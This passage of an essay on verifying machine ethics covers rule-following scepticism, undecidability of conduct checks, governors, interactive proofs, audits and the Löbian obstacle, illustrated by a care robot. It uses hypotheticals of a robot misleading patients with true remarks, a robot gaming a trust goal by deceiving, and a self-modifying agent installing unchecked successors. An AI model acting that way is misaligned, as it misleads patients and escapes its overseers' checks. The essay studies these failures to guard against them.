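If she replies that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, so that it means ordinary counting for small heaps and something else for large ones. She also cannot appeal to what she told herself at the time, because she never gave herself an instruction about 68 + 57. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reproduces a passage in which Kripke says that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples".

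The sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect and that 68 plus 57 is 125. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition, and argues that there is none. Kripke calls the suggestion about quus wild and finds it intolerable to conclude that nobody ever means anything, but he thinks the challenge needs an answer.

A more ordinary version of the problem affects anyone who tests a machine. The smart home's four yes-or-no facts make 16 combinations. Each combination can be judged acceptable or unacceptable, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets of verdicts. Testing ten combinations leaves six untested, so 2⁶, or 64, sets still fit the results. With twenty facts and 28 tests, the number of sets that still fit has more than 300,000 digits.

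Testing all 16 combinations leaves only one possible set of verdicts for the smart home, but the home might still be following a rule that depends on something the list omits. Philosophers' standard example is "grue", a word for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Similarly, a home that evacuates people correctly only until New Year's Day would pass every test in December. More realistically, if a care robot's test conversations were all in English, its results would fit both "do not deceive patients" and "do not deceive patients in English".

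Most people would dismiss such rivals as needlessly complicated, and the philosopher David Lewis agreed. He argued that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction", and that this makes addition the better candidate for what someone means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports the objection that people don't work out what they mean by "plus" by comparing theories for simplicity. A preference for simple rules will usually help engineers rule out the New Year's home, but it can mislead them about moral rules, whose exceptions are often essential. For example, it would favor "tell patients their results" over "tell patients their results unless they have asked not to know".

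### Does a program settle which rule a machine follows?

A machine's rule-following seems easier to confirm than the woman's because engineers can read its instructions and work out what it will do with numbers nobody has entered. Commenters raised this objection on *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012), a blog post in which the philosopher Edward Feser uses Kripke's argument against the theory that the mind is a program running on the brain.

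Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains. A program is an abstract object that a physical machine only approximates, because the machine has limited memory, sometimes malfunctions, and eventually breaks. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous N, and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever enter into a machine, no machine will ever handle a case where multiplication and nultiplication differ.

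Kripke argues that we have to know which program a machine is supposed to run before we can tell whether it is malfunctioning. He is answering the natural reply that a calculator would give the true product if it had enough memory and never malfunctioned. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, so malfunctioning, he says, isn't a physical property like weight or temperature. A melted component is a fault in a machine for multiplying, but some stranger program could require it.

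A computer's adder that stores numbers in eight bits can't hold anything above 255, so it may start again from zero and give 44 as the sum of 200 and 100. It could be adding badly, or it could be correctly doing clock arithmetic, where four hours after ten is two. The circuit is the same either way, but we can check the designer's manual to see which operation was intended.

One of Feser's readers points out that we also have to decide what the voltages stand for. Depending on that decision, the same circuit can implement a strict rule or a lax one. Suppose the care robot checks a remark for falsehood and for misleading content, then sends both results to a gate whose output is high whenever at least one input is high. If a high voltage means "fault found", the gate rejects any remark that fails either check, including the palter about the doctor in surgery. If a high voltage means "all clear",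 the gate passes any remark that satisfies at least one check, including the palter, because it is true.

In a working robot, the wiring removes some of this freedom. If a high output cuts off the loudspeaker, then "high" amounts to "don't say it", whatever anyone calls it. But the wiring establishes only what the robot does, and whether it ought to keep quiet about the surgery depends on what its makers wanted. In Kripke's view, we can speak of a machine's program and its faults because people designed it with definite intentions. A machine that fell from the sky would have no such standard. Edward Stabler disputes Kripke's argument in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), maintaining that the usual account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function can meet the criticism without being circular.

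The dispute matters more for theories of the mind than for the care centre, because the robot's designers can write down what they intended. *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* (Buechner, 2018) nevertheless extends Kripke's argument to robots that act morally. The argument also explains why verification always requires comparing two things, in this case a program and the rule it was meant to follow. The exercise program that stops at the first exception, and so urges a patient in pain to carry on, perfectly implements the rule "stop at the first exception". It is faulty only when compared with the rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote.

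The appeal to designers is less helpful for trained systems. Nobody chose the billions of numbers in a language model one by one, so its makers had no particular program in mind that it might fail to run. They intended something like "it should not deceive patients". A malfunction therefore has to be defined as a failure to do what that sentence says, and the sceptic can then ask what they meant by "deceive".

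### Dispositions, communities and bedrock

Some philosophers have tried to answer the sceptic by appealing to the woman's dispositions, that is, to how she would respond in various circumstances. On the simplest version, she means addition by "plus" because she would give the sum when asked a "plus" question.

But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, but a person who could handle numbers of any length would need something like a brain the size of the universe. We can learn little about her present dispositions from what she would do with such a brain.

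People can also be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and gives 28 for 19 + 19. If dispositions determine meaning, Smith has correctly computed some other function. Jared Warren tries to avoid this result by counting only what people do in normal conditions, when they are not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. Critics respond that a clear-headed person could give the sum every time and still be wrong, if she meant quus.

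A machine's dispositions are unusually easy to study, since engineers can read its code and a model checker can search its runs. But a systematic bug is also a disposition. The faulty exercise program urges patients in pain to carry on even when the robot is fully charged, cool and working normally, so Warren's restriction wouldn't exclude it. If the robot's dispositions determined which rule it was following, no systematic bug would count as a mistake.

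Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the woman alone. Wittgenstein observes that a signpost guides people only where there is a custom of using signposts. Similarly, Kripke holds that other people may say the woman means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if her wrong answers aren't bizarre. Smith's 28 is a recognisable slip, but an answer of 5 for 68 + 57 would be bizarre.

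Nurses could apply this standard to the robot, and the ethicists who judged GenEth's verdicts did something similar. Kripke's condition about bizarre answers would improve such a test, because a percentage of agreement counts all errors equally. A robot that lets a palter through makes a mistake a new nurse might make. But if it tells a patient that it doesn't know when her daughter is coming, even though it has the calendar in front of it, it may not have understood the principle at all.

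Boghossian objects that the community's standard for saying that someone means addition is itself a rule, so if there are no facts about following rules, there are none about following this one. A more pressing limitation for the care centre is that nurses may disagree about palters, in which case the community has no verdict. Several copies of one language model can't replace a community, because they may share an error, as two translations by the same model may. Even if every nurse agreed about what counts as deceiving, they could all be wrong about whether deceiving is permissible.

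John McDowell thinks the sceptic's question mistakenly assumes that people must always interpret a rule before they can follow it. He reads Wittgenstein as making this point. Wittgenstein states a paradox: if any action can accord with a rule on some interpretation, any action can also conflict with it, and "accord" and "conflict" lose their meaning. But he immediately calls this a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". A walker who has learned to use signposts goes where the arrow points without first choosing a theory of what it means. If someone keeps asking her to justify this, she eventually runs out of reasons and can only reply, in Wittgenstein's words, "This is simply what I do."

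Alexander Miller develops the view that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule directly, without inferring from a further rule how to apply it, so the regress of rules for applying rules never starts. Critics still ask what makes one way of applying the rule correct and another incorrect.

A processor also carries out its instructions without interpreting them, so no regress stops it from running. But it runs a bad instruction just as directly as a good one. McDowell can distinguish correct from incorrect rule-following in people because a practice, as he understands it, already includes that difference. It isn't clear whether training a language model on nurses' verdicts makes it part of their practice or only gives it dispositions that resemble theirs. On McDowell's view, the robot wouldn't face the impossible task of proving that it understands "deceive" before it could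 avoid deceiving anyone. Its patients would still want evidence that it understands the word, and "this is simply what I do" wouldn't reassure them if it had just misled them.

### The Interpretation Problem

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein's remarks to machine ethics. Their Interpretation Problem is that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of interpretations, so an inventive machine may find one that is valid but that people disapprove of. Forbidding each bad interpretation won't end the problem, because the new prohibitions need interpreting too. They add that people's exposure to the problem grows with a machine's power to affect the world. A care robot with a strange interpretation of its goal can do much more harm than a chess program with one.

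Badea and Artus give an example from American football. Early in the sport's history, players began to link arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charge down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the authorities banned it. Badea and Artus infer that the rules exist to promote values they don't mention, such as skill and creativity. People may not realise that they hold such a value until a new tactic threatens it.

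The example is a good one, but it shows a clear set of rules permitting something bad, which is different from Kripke's problem. The players didn't reinterpret any rule, and nobody doubted that the rules allowed the wedge. "Never assert what you believe to be false" has the same defect, because it clearly permits palters. People can repair such a rule without refuting any sceptic, as the football authorities did. An unlimited number of interpretations also doesn't make every action permissible. There are endless ways to score in soccer, but an outfield player can't score by throwing the ball into the net.

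Badea and Artus divide a moral machine's errors into two kinds:

- A **mistake of intention** concerns what the machine ought to do, either its goals or the limits on how it may pursue them.
- An **instrumental mistake** concerns the facts, such as a false belief or a wrong prediction about what an act will cause.

The robot makes a mistake of intention when it misleads a patient about her scan, and an instrumental mistake when it announces a visit that the daughter has cancelled. Badea and Artus suggest supplying a machine with the relevant facts by hand, so that any remaining errors must be mistakes of intention. This usefully separates empirical faults from the rest. But a mistake of intention can come from a bad principle or from a bad encoding of a good one, so an engineer who finds such a mistake still doesn't know which of the two to fix.

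Badea and Artus's remedy is to build the machine around values, such as honesty, that stand outside the rules and guide their interpretation. The machine would give these values priority over its practical goals and try to develop a virtuous character. Because they doubt that anyone can state a value unambiguously, they want designers to "show, not tell" by repeatedly adjusting the machine in response to its behavior, with people as its moral examples. They also recommend what they call relational values. For example, the machine could aim to be trusted by particular people, whose opinion it can measure, instead of aiming at honesty in the abstract.

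The values need interpreting as well. Badea and Artus reject adding "always interpret the rules artistically" to the rules of a game, since players would have to interpret that too. The same is true of "be honest". They accept that any programming has to start from symbols, and hope that ranking the values by importance will make their meaning more precise. But a robot that ranks honesty above comfort still has to work out whether the remark about surgery is dishonest. Showing a machine the values through examples has the same limits as testing it, because a finite number of examples fits many values.

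Trust is easier to measure than honesty, but a robot can be trusted without being honest. A patient who never learns that the doctor had already read her scan will trust the robot as much as before, and perhaps more, because it calmed her down. If the robot's goal is to be trusted, misleading people can serve that goal whenever they are unlikely to find out.

Values can still improve a machine without ending the regress. Suppose the robot has both the engineer's rule and a statement of the rule's purpose, that patients should be able to rely on what the robot leads them to believe. The rule permits the remark about surgery, but the purpose counts against it. That conflict indicates that something is wrong, and a robot with only the rule would never encounter it.

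### What sceptical doubt changes in practice

Kripke's sceptical argument applies equally to calculators, nurses and care robots, so it gives the centre no reason to trust a robot less than a nurse, or one encoding less than another. Ordinary doubts about encodings do give reasons to trust some less than others. For example, Singh's eight tests of Kantian formalisations, though incomplete, gave a reason to prefer one version to another.

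Nobody can test a program against every rival rule, but engineers can work out which rival rules would result from likely mistakes, such as a missing exception, exceptions in the wrong order or a number too large for the memory. They can then test a case where the rival and the intended rule give different answers. Adding 68 and 57 distinguishes addition from quaddition, while a thousand sums with numbers below 57 would not. Reading the code is better, because it can rule out a hidden clause about New Year's Day, provided that the hardware works as its designers intended. Wittgenstein warns that people easily forget this proviso and talk about a machine as if its parts could never bend, break or melt. Engineers can't read a language model's parameters in this way, so they have to rely more on tests and choose them more carefully.

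The newspaper example rules out confirmation by anything that would have agreed with the answer whether or not it was right, but a machine can still perform some useful checks on itself. A calculator that gives 5 for 68 + 57 can subtract 57 from its answer, get −52 instead of 68, and detect the error, unless its subtraction has a matching fault. Whether the same machine or a second one runs the check, it can confirm an answer only if it would have come out differently had the answer been wrong.

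Kant's regress means that the managers can't define every term, but they can choose where to stop. It is sensible to stop at terms that the staff apply in the same way without discussion. The terms in "Had the doctor read the scan when the robot spoke?" probably need no further definition, but those in "Would a reasonable patient be misled?" might.

In some cases the managers will find that they never meant anything definite. The philosopher George Wilson draws a moderate lesson from Kripke's argument, that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". If the managers decide this week that the robot must not mislead patients with true remarks, they may be settling what their instruction means instead of reporting what they meant when they wrote it. Once they write the decision down, engineers can test the robot against it.

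## Which self-checks can be proved to work?

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thinks of. Even after the managers have written down what the robot must never do, no program can read the code of every possible robot and correctly determine whether that robot will ever do it. Some narrower checks do come with a mathematical guarantee.

### Why no program can check all the others

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still running after a year may stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

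Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short version of the proof. Suppose a program A could always tell. A programmer could then use A to write another program, A′, which takes the code of any program B and does the following:

1. It uses A to find out whether B would stop when run on its own code.
2. If the answer is yes, A′ loops forever.
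3. If the answer is no, A′ stops.

Now suppose A′ runs on its own code. If it stops, A must have predicted that it wouldn't. If it loops forever, A must have predicted that it would stop. A is wrong either way, so no program like A can exist.

The same argument works for moral rules. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given robot will ever lie to a patient. Take any program B and design a robot that runs the first n steps of B before it gives its nth answer. The robot answers honestly until B stops, and then it lies. It will therefore lie at some point if and only if B stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Englert and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the task remains impossible even if every program is guaranteed to finish quickly, in time proportional to the length of its input.

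Rice's theorem (1953) is more general. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) applies this theorem to rules of conduct. Jilk defines a history as a sequence in which an agent's actions alternate with its perceptions, and a rule as a set of acceptable histories. If a rule forbids something and always leaves the agent at least one acceptable action, no procedure can determine for every agent whether it always obeys the rule.

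Englert and colleagues turn the result into a version of the trolley problem. A seemingly repentant villainess has written the software for a railway switch. A robot guard has the source code and must release her if the software will never send a train towards the workers on a closed track, and detain her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can choose correctly for all the software she might have written. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

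*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem that artificial agents are fundamentally limited because they can't determine in advance whether they will find an answer or search indefinitely. In practice, a deadline removes much of this difficulty. For example, a care robot can call a nurse if it hasn't reached a verdict after two seconds. It doesn't need to know whether more time would have produced one.

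### Programs that are built to be checked

The theorems concern a checker that has to handle every program, but the care centre can refuse to install any program that its engineers can't check. Englert and colleagues recommend that the law require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof, checkable by computer, that the software meets the specification. A proof assistant can check a completed proof line by line and will always finish. This policy would reject some good programs because nobody had found a proof for them. A care centre can accept this, but in the robot guard's case it would be a mistake, because rejecting a good program there means detaining an innocent engineer.

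Jilk expected such proofs to take a lot of work, because engineers would need a new one after every change to the code. For a system that learns, the proof would also have to cover everything the system might perceive. Language models have since made proofs easier to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs, but rarely had to explain the reasoning. The theorem covers only programs that eventually stop.

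Another option is to keep the program small. Bremner and colleagues' governor could receive only 19,683 combinations of inputs, so the model checker could examine them all. Every real computer has a finite memory, so if it runs without new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, engineers could settle the halting problem for any real machine by waiting to see which happens. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so exhaustive search is practical only for small components or simplified models.

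Checking one act is also easier than checking all future behaviour. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that receives the history so far and the agent's next proposed act. It lets the act through if the rule allows it and substitutes an acceptable one otherwise. Engineers have to verify only the governor, and they don't have to change it when the agent learns or the agent's code changes. If every acceptable history leaves at least one acceptable next act, whatever happens between acts, checking one act at a time keeps the agent within the rule indefinitely.

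That condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the rule is that the robot must keep its promises, and the governor checks only whether each act breaks one. The robot could promise to be with one patient at three, then promise another patient the same. Neither promise breaks the rule when the robot makes it, but at three o'clock every available act does. The rule must also forbid the second promise.

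A governor also needs a rule that a computer can apply to each act, which may not be possible for acts that create new agents. If the robot proposes to install its own successor, the governor would have to determine whether the successor will always behave acceptably, which is the original problem again. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, but this restricts what successors can be like, and it may be undecidable whether a given act installs such a successor.

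Jilk also argues that attempts to guarantee outcomes in the physical world are futile, and wants people to stop using words like "ensure" and "prove" about the safety of general AI. That seems too strong if the guarantee states its assumptions. If we prove that nobody falls into the hole as long as the robot can always find a safe path, we have still proved something, and engineers know which assumption to examine.

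### How much computing moral reasoning takes

A check that is certain to finish can still take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar where taste depends on the combination of ingredients, so two delicious ones may be revolting together. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1, or more than a billion, possible salads. Someone who could judge one per second would need 34 years to find the best, or about 37 billion years with 60 ingredients. A care robot choosing among 30 optional tasks for its shift also faces more than a billion combinations if the tasks affect each other, as giving a patient a sleeping pill affects whether she can exercise afterwards.

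Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Stenseke finds that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics each raise problems that are mostly intractable in general, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion applies only to perfect machines, and a robot can do without the best of a billion schedules, as people do.

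Logics that can express more are generally harder for a machine to reason in. For standard modal logics, which use possible worlds, checking a formula against one model takes time proportional to the size of the problem. Determining whether the formula holds in every model is usually PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Deontic logics based on possible worlds often have the same difficulty. In one fragment of STIT, a logic of agents "seeing to it that" something happens, it is undecidable whether a formula can be true at all. Stenseke reports a tractable deontic logic by Guido Governatori and colleagues, but it allows only simple statements, their negations, and obligations or permissions concerning them. An engineer using it to state a rule about every patient would have to write a separate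 rule for each one.

All these results describe the worst case, and Stenseke points out that some logics with very bad worst cases are still useful for verifying programs. For many problems, checking a solution is also much easier than finding one. Finding a nursing rota that respects everyone's contract, holidays and training may be hard, but anyone can confirm that a finished rota does. Confirming that no such rota exists is usually harder, because there is no finished rota to check.

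### Confirming a prohibition and confirming a permission

The same difference affects any logic that forbids whatever leads to a contradiction, such as Olson's FULL. A machine can confirm a prohibition by finding one proof that ends in a contradiction. If such a proof exists, the machine will eventually find it by checking all possible proofs, shortest first. To confirm a permission, the machine has to establish that no proof ends in a contradiction, and it can't do this by checking proofs one at a time because there are infinitely many.

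FULL includes first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every first-order formula whether it is provable. The search through the list already confirms every provable formula, so no procedure can confirm every case where there is no proof. In FULL, those cases are the permissions.

Olson's examples fit this pattern. Olson proves the three prohibitions, on false promises, murder and never helping. Olson also considers a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life, and concludes that the surgeon's maxim is permissible because it wouldn't produce a contradiction. That is plausible, but Olson doesn't prove it.

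A machine can confirm some permissions by finding a model in which all the formulas are true, since formulas that are true together can't lead to a contradiction. If there is a model with finitely many people and acts, a program such as Nitpick can find it, given enough time. But some consistent sets of formulas have only infinite models, such as the pair "there is a promise" and "every promise is followed by a later one", if no promise can be later than itself and "later" is transitive. In such a case, the searches for a contradiction and for a finite model might both run forever. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the number of patients, staff and acts in advance. For FULL, they would also need a precise definition of when its formulas about willing and causing are true in a model, which Olson has left for future work.

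FULL has a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if it can't be proved permissible. Strictly, the rule applies only when no proof exists, and a machine can't always find that out. A programmer would probably set a deadline instead, so that the machine forbids anything it hasn't proved permissible within ten seconds. The machine might then forbid the surgery only because it ran out of time. Worse, FULL makes an act obligatory when omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible, so a machine that ran out of time on both operating and not operating would classify the operation as both obligatory and impermissible. If the machine instead permitted whatever it hadn't refuted within ten seconds, it would permit a murder when the proof against it took longer than that.

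Permissions are also less stable. A machine that has derived a contradiction from certain facts can still derive it after learning more, but new information can overturn a permission. In Olson's murder example, a machine that didn't know anybody else wanted the job might judge the murder permissible, and would have to reconsider when it found out.

### Checking an answer without trusting the program

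Engineers can also check each answer as it arrives instead of proving that the program is always right. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea, called program checking, in the late 1980s. A checker for a task may run the program on other inputs but doesn't need to see its code. It almost always accepts the answer if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always rejects the answer if it is wrong. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be much faster than any program that does the task, so it can't just repeat the calculation.

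An older test by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds checks whether a program has correctly multiplied two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B. The test multiplies B by a column r of random zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with the program's answer, C, times r. If C is right, the two results always agree.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the program gives 9 in place of 8. There are four possible choices of r:

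| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | no |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | yes |

The test misses the error at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose we have chosen every number in r except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry in C. Changing that last number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in the entry's row. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices, so the test finds the error with a probability of at least 1/2.

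If C contains an error, the probability that 20 rounds with fresh random numbers all miss it is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion individual multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million. This limit on the probability of a missed error holds whether a good program, a damaged chip or a language model produced C, provided that it couldn't predict r.

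A care robot could use the test to check part of its moral reasoning. Suppose one matrix lists how each act scores under every combination of moral theory and facts, and another lists how probable each combination is for each patient. Their product gives the expected score of every act for every patient. The test would catch a multiplication error, but not a wrong score in the first matrix, such as a +10 that an engineer had mistakenly given to a misleading remark.

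### Models that prove their answers

Nobody has a test like Freivalds's for most of the questions people ask language models. A student may know that a model gets 90% of algebra questions right without knowing whether it got hers right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove each answer to a verifier, a simple program that people write by hand. The verifier sends the model a series of queries and then accepts or rejects the answer.

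The method uses interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. The verifier has to meet two conditions for every possible input:

- **Completeness:** some prover can always convince it of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince it of a wrong answer except with a small probability s, even a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works.

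Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it is enough to show that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6. No such equation exists for a wrong answer like 3, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. According to a summary of the paper on PaperNotes, the best training method produced a model whose proofs passed verification 96% of the time. Users can discard the answers that fail, which they couldn't do with a model that was right 96% of the time but gave no proofs.

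If the model convinces the verifier with probability β, its answers are correct with a probability of at least β − s, where s is the verifier's maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer. This error rate has to be very small if users ask again after each rejection. If s is 1%, a model that gives 100 wrong answers in a row could have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. These problems include checking whether a formula holds in all models of the standard modal logics that Stenseke discusses. Both "yes" and "no" answers can have interactive proofs, so in these simpler logics a prover could convince a fast verifier that no contradiction follows from a maxim. This would remove the asymmetry between prohibitions and permissions, although the prover might need an impractical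 amount of computing.

Amit and colleagues also proposed using the verifier's decisions as rewards in training. Developers now widely use a version of this, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It can make a model more accurate, but a user who receives only the model's answer gets no proof that it is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying models either uses verification only in training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for a short program that divides numbers, but less so for a nurse judging a long argument about whether a remark is misleading.

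A later paper, *Verify to Amplify* (2026), replaces the handwritten verifier with one that learns. Models build an argument step by step, and the verifier accepts or rejects each step. The models can be weak, as long as at least one has some minimum chance of producing a correct next step. If that chance is 20%, a ten-step argument built without a verifier has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being right throughout. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 attempts at each step, the chance rises to about 89%. But training the verifier requires an oracle, a source of correct verdicts on individual steps, and in ethics people may disagree about those verdicts.

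Another concern is how much computation the prover needs, since classical theory sets no limit on it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, proposes "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs for AI safety, which limit an honest prover's computation as well as the verifier's. The title refers to debate, an earlier proposal in which two models argue for rival answers in front of a judge.

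*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies similar ideas to averages, such as the share of a model's answers that are useful. Suppose the maker of a care robot claims that 80% of its answers are useful, but only 78% are. An auditor working alone would have to judge several thousand answers to detect this. Instead, the maker can judge 10,000 randomly chosen answers and give the auditor all the verdicts. To reach 80%, the maker has to falsify about 200 of them. If the auditor then rechecks 200 answers at random, the probability of missing every false verdict is about 2%. The maker must commit to the verdicts before learning which ones the auditor will recheck.

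Couteau and colleagues also allow for honest disagreement about what counts as useful. For yes-or-no verdicts, their guarantee applies only if the gap the auditor wants to detect is more than twice the rate of disagreement. If the maker and the auditor differ on 3% of answers, perhaps because they disagree about palters, the method can't reliably detect a gap of less than six percentage points. A more precise rule would reduce such disagreement, making the audit more sensitive as well as fairer.

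### Can a system trust its own proofs?

A robot that accepts only proved answers relies on the system in which it writes its proofs. If that system is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This follows from Löb's theorem (1955), by which any such system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P.

The proof uses a trick from Kurt Gödel's work, a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P". We can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

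1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S.
3. It is also provable that S is provable, since the system can check the proof of S.
4. From steps 2 and 3, P is provable.
5. By the original assumption, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 establish that if S is provable, then P. This is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S.
7. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

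If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, and so can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system's proof of its own consistency would be little evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) makes a similar point about programs that verify themselves, since an error in such a program could cause it to wrongly certify itself.

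The theorem causes trouble for an agent that plans to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. Suppose the care robot may install a new version of its software that will act only when it has proved that the act complies with the rules. The old version could conclude that all the new version's acts will comply if it could prove that whatever the new version's proof system proves is true. But it can't prove this in general if both versions use the same system. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this the Löbian obstacle. The old version could avoid it by proving in advance that each particular act will comply, but it could predict and check every act only if the new version were no smarter than itself.

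According to the online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent can prove another agent trustworthy only if the other's reasoning system is strictly weaker. This suggests a chain of agents in which the first uses the strongest system and each successor uses a slightly weaker one that its predecessor can prove consistent. But each successor would be able to prove less, and the chain would eventually run out. Because a sensible sequence of agents should be able to continue indefinitely, *a simple model of the loebstacle* instead explores agents that all use the same system.

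Limiting the length of proofs also helps. For any particular P, a system can prove "if P has a proof of at most a million symbols, then P" by checking every proof up to that length. If one of them proves P, the system has proved P, and if none does, the condition is false, so the if-then statement is true. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, lists this as a proposed solution, with the objection that it fails for deep reasoning, which needs longer proofs. The notes also list logical inductors, agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and so can trust their own reasoning without being certain of it. Soares and Fallenstein warn that many of the obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

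*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent can believe its logic is sound without proving it. The essay argues that any agent that acts on its proofs already holds this belief, so it can extend the same trust to another agent's proofs in the same logic. Mathematicians do the same, and this removes the paralysis, but it gives the agent no new reason to think the logic is sound.

In many cases engineers can avoid the problem by having the robot present its proofs. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying systems should attach a proof to every modification. An unchanging checker can then examine each proof as it arrives, without a prior guarantee that all future proofs will be sound. People still have to trust the checker, but it can be short enough for them to read, and it should be the one part of the robot that the robot can't modify.

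### A guarantee for the rule as written

Amit and colleagues start from a "ground truth", a function that specifies the correct output for each input, and people design the verifier to fit that function. Nobody disputes the function for greatest common divisors. For a care robot, someone would have to write a function that sorts remarks into deceptive and acceptable ones. If the engineers used "never assert what you believe to be false", the robot could prove that its remark about the doctor in surgery was acceptable. The proof would be valid, but the remark would still mislead the patient. Jilk's governor would also let the remark through if it applied the same rule.

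Couteau and colleagues have the same reservation about their audits. A certificate covers only the number defined by the evaluation rule, and only for the kind of cases the auditors sampled. Any change to the rule or the model requires a new certificate. Suppose the auditors use computer-generated conversations, and the probability of any event in these differs from its probability on the ward by at most one percentage point. A claim about all patients can then be off by at most one point. For a group that appears in only 10% of the generated conversations, such as patients with dementia, the limit is about 22 points.

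Choosing how to measure error can itself be a moral choice. If the robot misleads 1% of men and 2% of women, the difference is one percentage point, the same as between 51% and 52%. But the ratio is much larger in the first case, where women are twice as likely as men to be misled. Couteau and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and describe it as a normative question, so the centre has to decide whether the difference or the ratio matters before anyone can certify that the gap is small.

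## What should a machine do when doubt remains after checking?

Even after proofs and tests, the care robot will often have to choose what to do while its makers still have doubts about its encoding. It can act on the encoding, ask a person, or abstain.

### Acting, asking and abstaining

Suppose the robot's encoding of "do not deceive patients" permits a remark that would calm a worried patient. The engineers think the encoding is faithful with a probability of 0.9. If it is, the remark gains 10. If it isn't, the remark loses 100, perhaps because the patient finds out and stops believing the staff. Saying nothing scores 0. The robot can also ask a manager whether the rule allows the remark. This costs 2 in the manager's time, and we can assume for now that the answer is always correct. Weighting each result by its probability, as with expected choiceworthiness, gives these values:

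- **acting:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- **abstaining:** 0
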